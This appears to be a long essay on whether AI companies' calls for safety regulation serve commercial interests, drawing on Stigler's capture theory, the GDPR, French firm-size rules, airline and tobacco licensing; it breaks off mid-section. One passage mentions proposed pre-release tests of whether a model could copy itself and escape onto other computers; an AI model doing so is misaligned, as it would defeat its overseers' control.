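# Do commercial interests distort advocacy for AI safety rules?

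## The accusation and the terms needed to judge it

Since 2023, several of the companies that train the most capable AI models have asked governments to regulate those models, citing the technology's dangers. Critics suspect a commercial motive as well. A rule that costs every firm money or makes every firm ask permission may hurt small firms more than rich ones, so an established company (an incumbent) could profit from the restrictions it recommends in the name of safety. Critics fear regulatory capture, which is the steering of a law or regulator toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

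In a post on X on 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the post the same day. In the next sentence of the post, Sacks called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

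Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark's proposed remedy was mild. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought the company agreed with the administration on many things. A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported a rebuttal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a defence of the company by the investor Reid Hoffman.

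In two sentences, Sacks claimed that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, that it does so to gain an advantage, that its campaign has worked in the states, and that the resulting laws do damage. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

### What Altman asked for in 2023

The suspicion predates this quarrel. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems.

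When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman made three proposals. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Safety standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check the results. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, and Altman said that the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, but that he preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

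On a hostile reading, OpenAI already had GPT-4, Microsoft's backing and the staff to deal with an agency, and its chief executive was asking Congress to require a permit of anyone who tried to catch up. Senators and witnesses raised this worry at the hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted stricter rules than Altman did, said that any new agency risked regulatory capture and that Congress might impose "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that rules can help large firms grow larger. Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and cited a hundred years of American history as evidence.

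Some of what Altman said doesn't fit the hostile reading well. He asked Congress to leave room for small companies, researchers and open-source developers (those who publish their models for others to use). He said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", and warned that regulation could impose a burden that OpenAI could carry but a smaller firm could not. He also said that licensing was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023. These concessions don't settle the matter, because the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear is a well-funded company about to cross the threshold, and an exemption for small firms wouldn't help that company. But they do mean that a critic has to argue about where the threshold would fall and what a licence would cost, rather than just point to the word "licence".

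A commercial motive is also easy to find for the other company's position. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM worked with its own large language models and sold to business clients, so a rule that didn't cover building models would have suited it well enough. Because people can find such a motive behind nearly every position, finding one is weak evidence against any particular position.

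### Five kinds of rule

The accusation is hard to judge partly because "regulation" in this debate covers five different things, all of which came up that morning in 2023. They differ most in what they let a company do before it has satisfied anyone.

**Disclosure** rules require a developer to publish or report information such as test results, known weaknesses or the data used to train a model. The developer can train and sell models as before, provided it discloses this information. Altman, Marcus and Montgomery all supported some version of disclosure, and Clark's 2025 call for openness is another example.

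**Mandatory testing** requires the developer to run tests or let outsiders run them. If the developer only has to report a bad result, the rule is close to disclosure. If a bad result blocks release, as in Altman's list of tests that a model must pass, the rule works much like a licence.

**Licensing** forbids the activity until an authority approves the firm or the product. Marcus's model was the Food and Drug Administration, which requires the company to make a case that the benefits outweigh the harms. The capture argument fits this kind of rule best, because the authority can refuse approval or delay it for a long time.

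Under **liability**, a company needs no prior approval but must pay for the harm it causes. Hawley offered this as an alternative to an agency ("Why don't we just let people sue you?") and proposed a federal right for injured people to sue. Marcus thought it too slow, since a lawsuit can take ten years or more, and pointed to harms, such as mass misinformation, that don't clearly fit existing law. Altman said he favoured clearer laws on liability but did not endorse Hawley's plan.

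**An agreed slowdown** means that developers hold back together for a time. An open letter had asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Marcus had signed it. Altman rejected a fixed-length pause and preferred standards that a model must meet, while Senator Cory Booker said nobody was going to pause. Amodei revived the idea in another form in September 2026, when he called on the industry to pace its development.

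A company can sincerely favour one of these and fight another, and its interest in each may differ. So we learn very little from hearing that AI companies "want regulation" unless we know which kind. Blumenthal, who had sat through many such hearings, remarked that industries often say they favour rules and then dislike every particular rule anyone proposes.

### Regulation that an industry acquires

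The theory behind Sacks's phrase comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was attacking what economists call the public-interest theory, which holds that governments regulate to protect the public, chiefly where markets fail, and that a harmful rule is either necessary for some social goal or a mistake. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article that made the idea famous.

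Stigler asked why American oil refiners had sought limits on imported oil instead of cash from the government. The limits they obtained cost consumers, by his figure, $5 billion a year or more. He argued that a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while a control on entry keeps the gain among existing firms. He hypothesized more generally that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

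Voters put up with such a rule because each loses only a little from it and has no reason to spend time finding out about it, while the industry stands to gain a lot and can offer politicians votes and money. ProMarket (2021) traces the point to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. By the same reasoning, Stigler expected campaigns for licensing to be least successful where the people they would hurt were also few and organised, and he found that states with many livestock farmers were slower to license veterinarians.

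Stigler's evidence is more mixed than his slogan. In one test he looked at the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. Together these factors account for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The first two reflect private interests. He included the third because the public would worry about damage to its highways, although he granted that the link could have other causes. So something like the public interest seems to have influenced even these rules. For occupational licensing, he admitted that his results were "not robust", and over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A ProMarket essay published fifty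 years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler's article is also hard to apply to AI because it mainly concerns conflict between an industry and its customers and would-be entrants, whereas the complaint about AI rules concerns conflict between a few large developers and smaller ones. Within an industry, he thought politics tended to help the smaller firms. When the government allocated oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

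Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed regulations inside the US government, noticed in the 1970s that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without competition from legal sellers. The two groups did not need an agreement with each other, and the Baptists could be entirely sincere.

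In a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They want the sale of alcohol restricted but would oppose a ban on drinking it. He therefore told readers to look for signs in the text of a rule, such as stricter standards for new plants than for old ones. His favourite case is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power station, even one that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups were pleased, but the air improved less than it might have.

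In Yandle's original story, the sincere believer and the party that profits are separate, but Sacks's accusation puts one company in both roles. Yandle later found such cases among energy firms that took up the climate cause. They are harder to judge because the same person may both sincerely believe in a rule and profit from it.

### From a private interest to a worse law

Commercial interest can distort safety policy in three senses, which people who argue about capture often confuse. It may change **what companies advocate**, compared with what they would say if they had nothing to gain. For example, a developer might press for tests that it can pass cheaply and stay quiet about liability. It may change **what governments adopt**, so that a legislature passes a different law from the one it would have passed without the lobbying, or passes none. Or it may change **how well the result protects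 people**, compared with the law that would otherwise have passed. Lobbying against a rule can distort policy in all three senses, just as lobbying for one can.

The full accusation needs a chain of five claims:

1. The rule favours incumbents over their competitors.
2. The incumbents know this.
3. The knowledge shapes what they advocate.
4. Their advocacy succeeds, in that the law would have been different without it.
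5. The policy is worse for the public as a result.

Critics tend to offer good evidence for the first claim and treat it as evidence for the rest. Even if each of the five claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that the cost of complying with the Dodd-Frank reforms, which Congress imposed on American banks in 2010, drove many smaller banks out of business. This is evidence that the law gave large banks an advantage, but not that they asked for the law or even foresaw its effect on small banks.

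Altman's testimony shows that he knew some regulatory burdens would stop a smaller company but not his own. It is less clear whether this knowledge shaped his proposal, since he raised the point while asking for lighter treatment of small firms. The hearing also produced two statements about his motives, but neither is strong evidence. Altman said that he held no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive can want his company to win without owning any of it. Marcus, who sat beside him, said that Altman's fears were sincere, but someone with sincere fears can still prefer the remedy that suits his firm.

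Even if self-interest shaped the proposal, it distorted at most advocacy and not federal law, because Congress has still not created the licensing agency more than three years later. Sacks makes a stronger claim about Anthropic when he holds it responsible for what the states have done. Supporting that claim would require showing that particular legislatures passed particular provisions that they would not have passed without the company.

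Successful lobbying also does not prove that the public lost. Peltzman accepts that rules may on balance improve health or safety and still weaken competition. His example is the approval of new drugs, where large established firms can bear the cost of proving safety and effectiveness far more easily than small innovators can. To judge whether such a rule leaves people worse off, one has to weigh the harm it prevents against the products and competitors it keeps out, then compare the result with what a realistic alternative would have achieved, regardless of why firms lobbied for the rule.

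## How fixed compliance costs favour large firms

The claim that safety rules favour incumbents starts from the fact that some compliance costs stay the same however much a firm sells. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to buy a yearly audit for $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it on the audit. A developer with $50 million spends 10 per cent, which could be its entire profit.

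Costs that grow with sales don't favour large firms in this way. If developers had to spend a tenth of a cent on safety checks for every query their models answered, two that charged the same price per query would spend the same share of their revenue on the checks, whatever their size. Most rules impose both kinds of cost. Writing a safety plan costs roughly the same at any scale, while monitoring how customers use a model costs more as the number of customers grows.

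Executives of large technology companies know that compliance is easier for large firms. In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg said that following more rules is something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do", and that a company just starting out might find it harder. Reason magazine's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* uses the remark to criticise Anthropic and OpenAI. It rejects OpenAI's statement in April 2026 that it wanted regulation "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture" but to protect children, reduce national security risks and encourage innovation.

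Zuckerberg's remark is good evidence that large companies foresee the advantage, but weaker evidence that they seek rules to gain it, since someone with that plan would have had a reason to keep quiet. His own company also hasn't acted as if the advantage were decisive. According to Reason, Meta, Facebook's parent company, was the only major American developer without a voluntary agreement to share its models with the government for review.

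### Raising rivals' costs

A firm that loses less than its rivals hasn't necessarily gained. The developer with $10 billion in revenue is still $5 million poorer after its audit, unless the rule also lets it sell more or charge more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when that happens.

Antitrust lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The large firm loses money faster than its rivals do, and it profits only if they leave and it can then raise its prices. Raising rivals' costs avoids both problems. A rival with higher costs quickly cuts its output, so the large firm can raise its price or market share at once, even if the rival survives. Government regulation is one way to raise rivals' costs, and Salop and Scheffman remarked that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals "while being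 virtually costless to the predator".

A cost doesn't have to be fixed to favour large firms. One example is an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining. Higher wages hurt the small companies, which relied on labour, more than the large ones, which relied on machines.

Their model has many small firms and one dominant firm, which serves whatever demand the small firms leave. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell its old quantity for more. It gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does. If the dominant firm sells 1 billion units, and a rule raises its cost by 1 cent a unit and the price by 3 cents, it takes in $30 million more and spends $10 million more, a gain of $20 million before any lost sales. If the price rises by only half a cent, it loses $5 million.

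Lost sales can wipe out the gain. Suppose the incumbent made 10 cents on each unit before the rule and makes 12 cents after it. If the higher price reduces its sales by a sixth, its total profit is the same as before.

How far the price rises depends on more than the harm to rivals. Let σ be the dominant firm's share of the market. Let *d* be the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price goes up by 1 per cent, and *s* the percentage by which the small firms then increase their output. If the dominant firm keeps its own output constant, the model implies that, for small changes,

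price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost × (1 − σ)*s* / [(1 − σ)*s* + *d*]

where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. With half the market and both responses equal to 1, the fraction is one third, so rivals' costs must rise by 9 cents a unit to push the price up by 3. With 80 per cent of the market the fraction is one sixth, and rivals' costs must rise by 18 cents. The price follows rivals' costs most closely when customers have nowhere else to go.

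The audit example is hard to reconcile with the formula. A flat fee adds nothing to the cost of answering one more query, so it raises prices only if it drives some developers out or discourages others from starting, a possibility Salop and Scheffman allow for. But if a developer with $50 million in revenue closes, a frontier developer can hardly charge more, because its customers can still switch to another frontier developer that has a similar income and bought the same audit. The incumbent gains much more if the small firm would have grown into a serious competitor. A critic therefore has to show that a cost of this size would stop a company that must raise enormous sums for computing power anyway.

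Compliance costs may hurt customers even when they hurt no competitor. A cost that falls equally on every firm can raise a whole industry's profits if barriers keep new firms out, marginal costs rise by more than average costs, and customers don't buy much less when prices go up. But customers may be better off, even at a higher price, if a rule makes them want the product more, for instance because they trust a model that someone has checked.

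A critique from the Cato Institute judged the theory no more valid than the stories about predatory pricing, which economists had widely discarded. Much of that dispute concerns private tactics, such as exclusive deals with suppliers, which a firm has to pay for and maintain by itself, whereas a law binds competitors without that effort. Still, the theory only describes a possibility, and whether a particular AI rule fits it depends on whose costs rise and by how much.

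### When the advantage shrinks or reverses

The simplest way to protect small firms is to exempt them. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require independent audits every six months, but only of companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer with $50 million in revenue would pay nothing under such a rule, which would put larger incumbents at a disadvantage.

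The exemption doesn't help a mid-sized challenger. If each audit cost $5 million, two audits a year would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 2 per cent for one with just over $500 million.

Compliance costs may also grow with what a model can do. Testers can quickly establish that a weak model can't help anyone break into a computer network. A strong model takes longer to test, and if it proves dangerous, its developer may also have to pay for tighter security and monitoring. The leading developer then pays first, and those behind it can copy its methods. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 that grew out of the June draft, would set obligations according to what a system can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

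Delay can cost far more than an audit. If a new model would add 10 per cent to the $10 billion developer's annual revenue, a three-month delay for review would cost it $250 million in revenue, fifty times the price of the audit. Competitors whose weaker models need only a short review would gain customers while it waits. But delay favours the incumbent when it is already selling and the challenger needs approval to enter the market.

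### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Researchers have measured these effects in other industries, many by studying the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018 and restricts how firms use personal data. It applies to firms of every size, wherever they are based, if they handle the data of EU residents. Even its maximum fine is proportionally larger for small firms. The limit is 4 per cent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a firm with revenue of €50 million could be fined up to 40 per cent of it.

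In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 15 per cent fewer suppliers. Sites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

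Fixed costs may have had little to do with it. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they preferred large ones because these offered a better product or carried less legal risk. Similarly, a bank choosing an AI model might feel safer with a well-known developer that has passed an audit, even if a smaller one could easily afford the same audit.

By the end of 2018, both the number of ties and the level of concentration across the market as a whole had returned to where they were before the law. Part of the change persisted only in advertising, where concentration had jumped by 25.3 per cent in the first week and was still 6.3 per cent higher at the end of the year. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. The use of such suppliers had also been growing for years and there was no clean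 control group, so Johnson and colleagues place more weight on the first weeks than on the later recovery. They observed market shares but not prices, so they could not test whether the large suppliers were able to charge more.

This study is relevant to AI because it shows that a broad rule can quickly shift business toward large suppliers without forbidding anyone to compete. We can't infer from it what a rule that bound only the largest suppliers would do, because the GDPR applied to suppliers of all sizes.

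*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, reports bigger losses on weaker evidence. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but about 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps disappeared, though these had accounted for only about 3.3 per cent of usage. The entry of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent. Entry of apps that later reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, which suggests that many of the apps that were never released would have found users.

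Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In 2018 the company purged outdated apps on a large scale for the first time, and its software was getting better at catching clones. More than a month before the law took effect, the number of apps on Google's store fell by over 116,000 in a single day. Apple's store had no comparable drop, though its number of apps continued an earlier decline.

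Janßen and colleagues concede that they have no control group. In the year after the law, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers left, while the average in six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. They take this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but the pattern would look the same if Google had been removing apps worldwide. Apps that asked for sensitive information left at nearly twice the rate of those that didn't (29.7 against 15.6 per cent within one quarter). This fits their explanation, although Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules.

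Google's clean-up of its own store is less likely to explain the fall in new apps, because they fell about as steeply on Apple's store, which the clean-up did not affect. The same team surveyed 650 German developers. One in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, and one in seven said they had withdrawn one from the market.

In AI, I would expect similar losses mainly among small companies that build products on other firms' models, if lawmakers applied the rules to those companies.

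A single programmer can make an app in a few weeks, so even a modest legal bill may exceed what the app would ever earn. Training a frontier model costs so much that an audit is a small item in the budget.

### French firms that stop at 49 workers

The GDPR applies to firms of all sizes, whereas many AI proposals apply only above a threshold. French labour law is a closer comparison. A firm with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report detailed information on its employees to the labour ministry, and meet several other duties. Many French firms have just under 50 workers.

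*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this pattern to estimate the cost of the duties from data on French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as firm size increases. In France there is a bulge just below 50 workers and a gap just above, after which the smooth decline resumes at a lower level. The bulge and the gap come from firms that stay below 50 workers to avoid the duties. The lower level after the gap means that firms that crossed the threshold are smaller than they would otherwise have been, as if they paid a tax on each worker. The estimated burden equals a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and most of it grows with the workforce.

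Small firms gain from this arrangement and large firms lose. Garicano and colleagues calculate that if wages could adjust freely, small firms' profits would rise by about 7 per cent, because the law lowers wages and exempt firms get cheaper labour without the duties. Large firms' profits would fall by more than 1 per cent. Workers lose the most. The total cost to the economy is 3.4 per cent of GDP given how little French wages can fall, or 1.3 per cent if wages were fully flexible.

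Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, instead attribute the gap at the same threshold mainly to a one-off cost of about one year's salary, which a firm pays when it first reaches 50 workers, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04 per cent. So economists disagree about whether the burden is mostly fixed, even with records on a whole country's firms.

Some of the bunching may come from firms misreporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that a large proportion of employers misstate their size in tax documents. They face no substantial penalty for this and can use the lower figure to escape the labour law. If many firms above the threshold never complied, the threshold cost the economy less than the other studies suggest.

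The French case shows that a threshold can make a rule favour small firms, and that companies near the threshold may stop growing or under-report their headcount. It can't be used to predict how AI developers would respond, because only a handful are near any frontier threshold, and a developer that stays below a limit on training computation may give up the capability its customers want, which is a much greater sacrifice than not hiring a fiftieth worker.

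### Audits or lawsuits

A more specific version of the accusation says that large developers ask for audits because they want to avoid lawsuits. In a Townhall column of September 2026, the commentator Erick Erickson pointed out that Amodei's essay on pacing asked for transparency and third-party auditing but, by his account, said nothing about product liability. A large company can absorb an audit easily and a start-up can't, the column argues, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic money. (Erickson adds that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

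To test the argument, suppose that ordinary claims for harm come to 0.1 per cent of revenue for each of the two developers from the start of this section.

| Cost to the developer | Revenue of $10 billion | Revenue of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit for everyone | $5 million (0.05%) | $5 million (10%) |
| Yearly audit, small firms exempt | $5 million (0.05%) | nothing |
| Ordinary liability claims | $10 million (0.1%) | $50,000 (0.1%) |
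| One judgment of $100 million | $100 million (1%) | $100 million (200%) |

Fixed compliance costs favour large firms if every developer needs an audit. The large developer then prefers the audit rule to ordinary claims, while the small one prefers the claims. If small firms are exempt, the small developer is also better off under the audit rule, because it pays nothing.

Liability is also harder on small firms than the third row suggests, because defending a lawsuit has a large fixed cost. Jones Walker's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a bill that would expand liability, warns that the exposure could particularly burden smaller developers that lack the resources to fight several enforcement actions at once. A single large judgment would bankrupt a small developer, and the people it had harmed would collect only what it had left. This also weakens liability as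 a safeguard against catastrophes, because a company that can't pay for the worst outcome has less reason to prevent it.

A company escapes liability by supporting audits only if the audits replace liability. The proposals differ on this, and some would increase both audits and liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would let people sue developers for negligence, for breach of warranty and, under strict liability, for harm that involved no carelessness, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). An earlier version of her proposal combined expanded liability with safety protocols for catastrophic risks and a federal evaluation programme for frontier systems, according to Jones Walker. A separate draft under negotiation in the Senate in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies,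 let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). How much that duty would add to liability depends on whether injured people could enforce it or only a regulator could.

According to Saxena, the House proposal would displace for three years state laws on how developers build models, but leave in place state rules on how people use AI and general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Most American product-liability law comes from the states, and a claim that a developer designed its model badly concerns how it built the model. Whether injured people could still bring such a claim would depend on the wording of the preemption clause and how courts read it.

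Audits could help plaintiffs win lawsuits, since an auditor's report that a developer ignored its own safety plan would be useful evidence. There would be much stronger reason to suspect a company of treating audits as a cheap substitute for liability if it lobbied for a clause shielding audited developers from lawsuits, or for preemption broad enough to have the same effect.

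## How a licence can keep competitors out

A company that can pay for an audit can keep selling while the auditors work. Under a licensing rule, it can't sell a model, or perhaps even train one, until an authority approves, so a challenger needs approval as well as money to enter the market.

### From application to renewal

Suppose a law forbids developers to release a model above some level of capability until an agency approves it. An established company and a new one each apply for approval of a new model. The agency has few reviewers, so both wait, which hurts the newcomer more because it has no older models to sell. Such a queue is a realistic worry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the US Commerce Department that tests models. Its budget is $15 million, but the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do its work under the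 administration's own AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

A licence applicant would also have to provide evidence that its model is safe enough. Officials who write the standard for that evidence will probably start from what the leading developers already do, because few other examples exist. If those developers block dangerous requests with a separate filtering program, officials may require such a program rather than a given level of safety. A challenger with a cheaper method that works as well would then have to copy the incumbents or persuade the agency to change its rules.

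During the review, the agency can ask for more tests, and some licensing laws let competitors object at a hearing. The agency then decides whether the application meets a standard in the statute, such as "safe" or "in the public interest". The vaguer the standard, the more the outcome depends on the official. The public blames an official who approves a product that later kills someone, but hardly notices when a good product never appears. This makes officials cautious, so they find it easier to trust a company they have dealt with for years.

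Finally, a licence may need **renewal**, which gives the agency power over incumbents too. But lawmakers often exempt products already on sale, because withdrawing them would upset customers, so only newcomers face the full review. Earlier approval can give firms a similar advantage. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts the manufacture and transfer of advanced chips for designers that lack official status. Designers based in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as "authorized", and those without an earlier "approved" status face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

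An agency should reject a dangerous product even though doing so reduces competition. A review of past licences therefore has to cover their effect on safety as well as the firms they kept out.

### Forty years without a new trunk airline

From 1938, an American airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly a route between states. The law gave certificates to airlines that were already operating. Anyone else had to show that "the public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and existing airlines could argue at the hearing that it didn't.

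In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy published a report on the practices of the Civil Aeronautics Board. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter scheduled domestic service, and it granted none. The Board could also keep a company out by delaying. World Airways, a charter company, applied in 1967 to sell cheap flights between New York and California. The Board did not act on the application for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

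Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The Board had no power over airlines that flew within a single state, and the subcommittee compared their fares with those on the routes it controlled. A flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while a slightly longer one from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. The protected airlines kept less of the extra money than one might expect. *Economic Regulation of Domestic Air Transport* (1974), by George Douglas and James Miller, describes how airlines that could not compete on price added flights instead, leaving many seats empty.

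Safety gained little or nothing from the limit on entry. A different body, the Federal Aviation Administration, certified aircraft, pilots and airline operations, and it continued to do so after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Nancy Rose found in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) that accident rates had kept falling, with no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. The Board issued certificates based on whether a new airline was needed, but a regulator can judge whether an airline is safe without deciding that. An AI licence that depended on whether the market needed another frontier developer would deserve the same suspicion.

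### Meat inspection and who paid for it

In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filth in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of it. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed federal inspection of all meat sold across state lines, funded by a fee on each animal. The packers fought the fee, and their allies in the House shifted the cost to taxpayers. The final law set aside $3 million a year from the Treasury for inspection.

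The historian Gabriel Kolko made the case a standard example of regulatory capture. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), he argued that the large packers wanted federal inspection because a government stamp would reassure buyers, especially in Europe, and because smaller packers would face the same controls. The packers had backed earlier inspection of meat for export. But the fight over the fee suggests that in 1906 they cared more about their own costs than about their rivals'. A fee per animal gives large packers no advantage because it grows with output, and when the Treasury paid instead, small packers avoided the fee too. The large packers got a valuable stamp at public expense, but this private benefit didn't keep competitors out.

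The sanitary rules were a better way to hurt small competitors, because rebuilding a dirty plant costs a small packer more per animal than a large one. But a small packer could avoid federal inspection by selling only within its own state. The law also can't be the reason a few firms dominated the trade, because they already did before 1906, largely thanks to refrigerated railway cars and their own distribution networks.

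Safety probably improved, but there are no reliable national figures on food poisoning from that time to show by how much. Inspectors could now examine every animal before and after slaughter and condemn diseased carcasses. They worked by sight, touch and smell, none of which detects bacteria. The government did not add routine testing for bacteria until 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers killed four children. Customers can go on trusting an approval long after the test behind it has stopped matching the main danger.

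### The cigarette maker that asked for regulation

Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, spent years lobbying for federal regulation of tobacco. It succeeded in 2009, with the support of leading public-health groups, when the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products. Rival companies called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

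The nickname referred partly to limits on advertising, which make it hard for any brand to win customers from the leading one. The rules for new products also helped the leading brand. Any product on the market on 15 February 2007 could stay there without review. A later product needed the FDA to find either that it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one or that selling it was appropriate for public health. Products launched before 22 March 2011 could stay on sale during the FDA's review if the maker had applied for equivalence by that date, but newer products could not be sold until the FDA had cleared them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that the FDA had received 3,788 applications for equivalence and decided six.

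Those six decisions don't show that the FDA was working for Philip Morris. They all concerned cigarettes made by Lorillard, which had opposed the law, and the FDA approved two and refused four. Philip Morris's motive was also less simple than the nickname implies. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone read the company's internal documents and concluded in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) that it hoped regulation would repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits. Those aims were self-interested but didn't depend on harming competitors.

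The exemption favoured cigarettes over e-cigarettes, which are far less harmful. Hardly any e-cigarettes had been on sale in February 2007, so when the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016, nearly all needed a full review, while old cigarette brands needed none. In 2021 the agency authorised its first e-cigarette, made by R.J. Reynolds, another large tobacco company, which had fought the law. Meanwhile shops sold huge numbers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, so the licence requirement mainly kept out companies that obeyed it.

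Public health did gain something from the law, which banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes, though not menthol. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues (2017) estimated that the ban cut the chance that a teenager smoked cigarettes by 17 per cent, but the chance of using any tobacco by only 6 per cent, because some switched to menthol, cigars or pipes. Smoking among adults has also fallen a lot since 2009, but it was already declining, and taxes and e-cigarettes contributed. The measured benefit comes from a ban that applied to every cigarette maker, and Congress could have passed that ban without exempting old brands from review.

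### Dentists, midwives and other licensed workers

By 2015 more than a quarter of American workers needed a licence to do their job, up from less than 5 per cent in the early 1950s, according to *Occupational Licensing*, a White House report of that year. Its review of research found higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but better quality in only two of twelve.

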